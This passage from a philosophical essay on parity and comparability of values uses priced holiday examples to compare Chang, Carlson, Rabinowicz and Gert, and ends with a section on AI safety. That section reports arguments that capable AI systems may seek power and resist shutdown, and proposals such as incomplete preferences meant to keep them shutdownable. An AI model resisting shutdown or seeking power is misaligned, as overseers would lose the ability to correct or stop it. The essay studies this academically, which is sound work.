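Someone who thinks comparability ends between A(3) and A(2) would expect every improvement to A(2) to cross that boundary, because A(2) is by definition the last trip before it. Elson argues that no chaining argument can succeed, which would rule out the strengthened version too. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, worries that the principle about small differences begs the question and leaves very little room for incomparability. Carlson concedes that without the chaining argument he has no obvious way to defend premise 5, but points out that Chang's own case for parity would then also be much weaker.

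Premise 6 amounts to the claim that there is no fifth basic way of being comparable. Chang accepts it, but admits that philosophers can disagree about it. Rabinowicz's scheme allows counterexamples. If preferring x to y and being indifferent are both permissible, but preferring y to x is not, then Rabinowicz would call x at least as good as y, though x is neither better than y, nor equally good, nor on a par with it. Carlson does not need this premise. Without it, his definition would pick out a broader relation, that of being comparable without being better, worse or equally good, and he would be content with that.

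The premises also imply, somewhat to Carlson's surprise, that x and y can be on a par even if everything better than x is also better than y. Everything better than A(2) is better than S(0), for example, but the definition puts these two on a par because S(4) is better than S(0) and almost better than A(2). It is natural to think that parity is ruled out in such cases, but Carlson replies that a weaker principle is enough, which rules it out only if x is also better than everything that y is better than. He thinks this principle is consistent with his other premises, and perhaps it is, but it is false of the trips, since A(2) is better than everything that S(0) is better than. Smaller steps of money would limit the problem to pairs right at the cutoff but wouldn't remove it. A defender could blame the artificially sharp cutoff, but the definition relies on that cutoff to ensure that there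 is a last trip that isn't better than S(0).

### Can betterness settle comparability?

Rabinowicz thinks that parity can't be defined by betterness alone, because betterness and equality determine which preferences rationality requires but not which others it permits. This argument relies on his own analysis of value, which Carlson doesn't assume.

Carlson also gives two small examples, restated here with trips, in which his definition and Rabinowicz's give different results. In the first, the only items are A(0), S(0) and A(1). A(1) is better than A(0), and it counts as almost better than S(0), trivially, because nothing is better than A(1). So Carlson's definition puts A(0) and S(0) on a par. But rationality may permit only a gap between them, which would make them incomparable for Rabinowicz. In the second example, the only items are A(0) and S(0). With no third item to satisfy Carlson's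 definition, they are not on a par, even if we may prefer either one.

Carlson has a good answer to both examples. His definition applies to all *possible* bearers of the kind of value in question, and two or three trips are obviously not all the possible holidays. Rabinowicz allows for this himself, since he says only that the definitions differ if we put no special restrictions on the domain. (Carlson does use a domain of just five items to show that parity sometimes carries over from one pair to the next, but he could have used something like our three destinations instead.)

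Adding more items doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose we include the full range of trips to both countries, and the only permissible preference ordering is again the betterness ordering itself, gaps included. We must then prefer A(3) to S(0), but the ordering has a gap between A(2) and S(0). For Rabinowicz, A(0) and S(0) are incomparable. For Carlson, they are on a par, because A(2) is still better than A(0) and almost better than S(0).

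Carlson has to say that this case is impossible, and the chaining premise allows him to. If A(3) is comparable with S(0), then so is A(2), and rationality can't go from requiring a preference to forbidding one because of a mere $100. That may well be true, but it is a substantive claim about value that doesn't follow from the logic of "better than".

It also limits what Carlson gains by making his conclusion conditional on the existence of parity. Someone could believe in parity because people may rationally have opposite preferences, and still think that some pairs like A(0) and S(0) are incomparable. This person would find Carlson's definition too broad. Carlson must assume both that parity exists and that the chaining argument works wherever his definition applies.

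### Definition and explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Carlson's 2010 article as a way to accept both parity and the trichotomy thesis. This is misleading if the thesis is that, of two comparable items, one must be better than the other or they must be equally good. Items on a par in Carlson's sense are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Believers in the trichotomy would still have to recognise parity as a fourth relation, though they could define it with the three they already had.

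Nolt (2022), in *Incomparable values*, still treats parity as an inadequately defined concept that obscures incomparability. Andersson (2017), in *How It All Relates*, notes that if Chang is right that parity is primitive, then none of Carlson, Gert and Rabinowicz can have analysed the relation she has in mind. He allows that she may be wrong, and considers Rabinowicz's account the most successful of the three.

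Carlson's definition seems more vulnerable than Rabinowicz's to Chang's point about defining red by the other colours. It makes the parity of A(0) and S(0) depend on a third trip, A(2), and on how that trip compares with every other possible holiday. Even if such a trip exists whenever two holidays are on a par, it is odd to suppose that their parity *consists* in this. Chang could accept the definition as a correct test but say that A(2) is better than A(0) without being better than S(0) because A(0) and S(0) are on a par.

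## Choosing between items on a par, and coherence arguments about AI

Suppose a traveller has booked A(1), the Australian trip with $100, and someone offers her S(0) in exchange. The two trips are on a par, so it seems she may accept. Someone else then offers her A(0) for S(0). These are also on a par, so she accepts again, and now she has the Australian trip without the $100. This is a money pump (Chang calls it a value pump), a series of choices that each seem allowed but leave the chooser with something worse than what she could have kept. The swaps could continue, since A(0) is on a par with S(-1), and S(-1) with A(-1). The traveller could also lose $400 in just two swaps, by exchanging A(1) for S(-1) and then S(-1) for A(-3).

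Swaps between equally good things are harmless, because however many an agent makes, she ends up with something as good as what she started with.

### Permission that depends on the past

Chang answered in 2005 that what we may choose sometimes depends on what we have already chosen. If the traveller took S(0) when she could have had A(1), she must not then swap S(0) for A(0). Someone who had never turned down A(1) could choose either S(0) or A(0).

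Chang uses this answer as a further argument for parity. She imagines a function that takes the available options and returns the verdict of reason. For a single choice between two options, the function may pick one, permit both, or return nothing, and these results naturally match betterness, equality and incomparability. Parity has a distinct role only when we consider series of choices, where Chang distinguishes three senses in which it may be "rationally permissible" to choose either option. If the options are equally good, we may choose either one whatever else we choose. If they are incomparable, we may choose either one only because the function returns no verdict for us to go against. If they are on a par, the function permits both, but on certain assumptions about our other choices.

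Chang points out that parity can exist without having a special role in choice. Derek Parfit thought we should treat "imprecisely equal" things just as we treat incomparable ones, and James Griffin thought we should treat "roughly equal" things as equals. But a special role would help Chang a lot, because it would give her a reason to believe in parity that doesn't depend on the chaining argument.

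But incomparable items can be money-pumped too, as she admits in a footnote. She replies that the two pumps have different sources, since the pump for parity arises from permissions and the pump for incomparability from the absence of any verdict. But the traveller loses $100 either way, and a believer in incomparability can condemn the loss without any verdict on Australia against South Africa, because A(1) is better than A(0) and someone who could have had A(1) shouldn't knowingly end up with A(0). So the dependence on past choices distinguishes parity from equality, but it doesn't seem to distinguish parity from incomparability.

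Chang has another way to tell them apart. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she assumes that people can choose rationally between careers or places to live, and that they can exercise their rational agency in doing so. She argues from this that such options aren't incomparable. She proposes that when the reasons we are given don't settle a choice, we can commit ourselves to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. A traveller who has committed herself to South Africa would then have a reason to refuse A(0). It is less clear what reason she would have if she had picked S(0) only because she had to pick something.

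### Can the reductive accounts explain this?

Gert also needs to stop the pump, so he adds a condition to his ranges of preference strengths. A rational person must not choose as if the trips had strengths that would make her inconsistent. If she chooses S(0) over A(1), she treats S(0) as at least as preferable as A(1). If she also chooses A(0) over S(0), she treats A(0) as at least as preferable as S(0). She has then treated A(0) as at least as preferable as A(1), which is a mistake.

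Chang calls this a "free-floating constraint". She says Gert adds it to his account of value, whereas believers in parity build it into the proper valuation of the items. Her description of Gert's model is fair, but she doesn't explain the constraint either, and only asserts that valuing two trips as on a par produces it.

Rabinowicz's model does better than both. Suppose the Australian bonus is again t dollars. A traveller prefers S(0) to A(1) only if t is below -100, and prefers A(0) to S(0) only if t is above 0. No single ordering contains both preferences, so a traveller who follows one ordering throughout will never make both swaps.

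She could still lose the money by switching from t = -200 in the morning to t = 100 in the afternoon. Each ordering is permissible, and the definition of parity doesn't rule out switching between them. Rabinowicz would need a further principle about when people may change their preferences. But people who think that nothing is on a par can also lose money by changing their minds, so this isn't a special weakness of his account.

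Rabinowicz mentions the two swaps as possible evidence that someone has preferential gaps. If she has no preference between S(0) and either Australian trip, and doesn't predict her own later choices, she may well make both swaps. But the evidence is indirect, since she could also make both swaps because her preferences have changed or are circular.

Carlson's definition has no implications for choice. He could add the rule that nobody should knowingly end up with something worse than she could have had, which can be stated using only "better than". So even if Chang is right that earlier choices constrain later ones, their doing so gives us little reason to think parity is basic.

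### Which options are worth choosing?

An obvious test of whether an option is worth choosing is whether it is at least as good as every alternative. When the only options are A(0) and S(0), neither passes. The usual remedy is to require only that no alternative be better, and both options pass that test.

Rabinowicz suspects that this is too lenient. He tentatively suggests that an option is worth choosing if, in at least one permissible ordering, no available option ranks above it. Any finite set of options contains at least one that meets this condition.

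To see how the tests differ, let M(n) be a holiday split evenly between the two countries, with n hundred dollars, and let each ordering give it half the Australian bonus. The traveller can choose A(0), S(0) or M(-1), the split holiday with a $100 surcharge. Three of the permissible orderings value these as follows, in dollars:

| Holiday | t = -250 | t = 0 | t = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(0) | -250 | 0 | 250 |
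| S(0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M(-1) | -225 | -100 | 25 |

M(-1) passes the lenient test because neither of the other holidays is better than it. The first ordering ranks it above A(0), and the last ranks it above S(0). But it fails Rabinowicz's test because every permissible ordering ranks another holiday above it. Half the bonus can't be worth more than both the whole bonus and no bonus, and the surcharge takes off another $100.

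M(-1) also passes a test of Chang's, which counts an option as worth choosing if it is comparable with every alternative and worse than none. Rabinowicz doubts that anyone could justify choosing such an option. His doubt seems reasonable, because whatever value of t a traveller settles on, she will prefer one of the other holidays to M(-1). If she books M(-1), though, she can fairly say that nobody can name the holiday she should have booked instead.

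But she might not settle on any value. Suppose K also contained an ordering with a gap wherever neither holiday is better. Nothing would rank above the split holiday, M(-1), in that ordering, so it would pass Rabinowicz's test after all. Whether the split holiday is worth choosing therefore depends on whether rationality permits gaps.

### Must capable agents have complete preferences?

Writers on AI safety have argued about a similar question, whether very capable AI systems will have gaps in their preferences. The debate starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Proponents of the coherence argument claim that an agent that can't be represented this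 way is liable to choose a course of action it considers worse than another it could have taken. They conclude that capable agents, which won't do that, will maximise expected utility. They often add that such agents will probably seek power and resist being shut down.

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem supports the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with avoidable losses, and the one cited theorem that links such losses to expected utility assumes completeness. The argument needs a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, offers one for completeness. It works just like the swaps of trips, and Thornley traces it back to Chang's 1997 introduction. Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so his case for those axioms also depends on this pump.

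Thornley objects that an agent with gaps is never forced to make both swaps. It can adopt a policy of never taking an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A(1), it refuses A(0) and keeps S(0).

Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent choose against its own preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose that it has turned down A(1) and now has to choose between A(0) and some other trip. The policy excludes A(0), which would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred A(0) to the other trip. But then both trips would be worse than A(1), and an agent that looked ahead wouldn't have turned A(1) down.

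In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) extends this result to choices under uncertainty. Under his rule, the agent compares whole plans and may pick any acceptable plan unless another acceptable plan beat it at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps have a reason to get rid of them. Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences, but he withdraws that defence here. Their example is about two people sharing a pizza, but the argument also works with trips. An agent that makes only the swaps it prefers won't give up A(0) for S(0), or S(0) for A(1), so it can't get from A(0) to A(1) by way of South Africa. It could instead commit in advance to making each of these swaps with a certain probability.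 If it chooses the probabilities well, it will end up with S(0) as often as before, and with A(1) in some of the cases where it would have had A(0). It does better by its own standards if it fills its gaps in this way.

An agent that foresees both offers doesn't need the commitment, because Petersen's rule already excludes the plan of keeping A(0) when A(1) is available. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents look ahead when they make commitments but not when they trade. They suggest that this may still be realistic if a designer or a training process shapes the preferences beforehand. This seems to be the most serious version of the objection, because training could remove an agent's gaps even if the agent had no reason to remove them. Whether it would is an empirical question, which Thornley's proof doesn't address.

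Another worry, which Petersen calls trammelling, is that the policy makes the agent behave more and more as if its preferences were complete. After turning down A(1), for example, it will always choose S(0) over A(0). Petersen replies that a mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it could just as well have set off for the water. He also proves limits on how far trammelling can go for agents that meet options they had never considered. The reply about the mule is correct, but people affected by the agent may care more about what it does after its early choices.

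Thornley wants AI systems to have gaps in their preferences, because he hopes this will make them safe to switch off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes Thornley's theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects if it keeps running to what it expects if the button is pressed. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, and so has none between an early shutdown and a late one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and argues that safe shutdown is impossible without incomplete preferences. Thorstad argues that remedies of this kind make systems considerably worse at their work. He also questions whether the theorem shows that we need them, giving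 the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when asked.

### Parity and completeness

Parity is a relation between the values of two items, while completeness is a property of an agent's preferences. In Rabinowicz's model, A(0) and S(0) are on a par even if every permissible ordering is complete. Each ordering with a bonus t is complete, so a traveller with t = 100 has no gaps in her preferences, and we can represent her as maximising a utility function. The trips are on a par because other people may have a different t. So if coherence arguments showed that every capable agent will have complete preferences, Rabinowicz could accept this and still believe in parity. If Gustafsson is right that rationality requires completeness, then no ordering in K has a gap and nothing is incomparable in Rabinowicz's sense, but items could still be on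 a par.

Chang holds that we can take attitudes to a choice other than preferring one item, preferring the other and being indifferent, and she thinks parity shows that standard decision theory is mistaken on this point. If rationality required completeness, it would forbid any further attitude. She therefore has more at stake than Gert or Carlson in Thornley's reply, which relies on much the same idea as her own answer to the pump. Gert thinks the three usual attitudes are enough to account for parity. For Carlson, which trips are on a par doesn't depend on whether anyone's preferences are complete.
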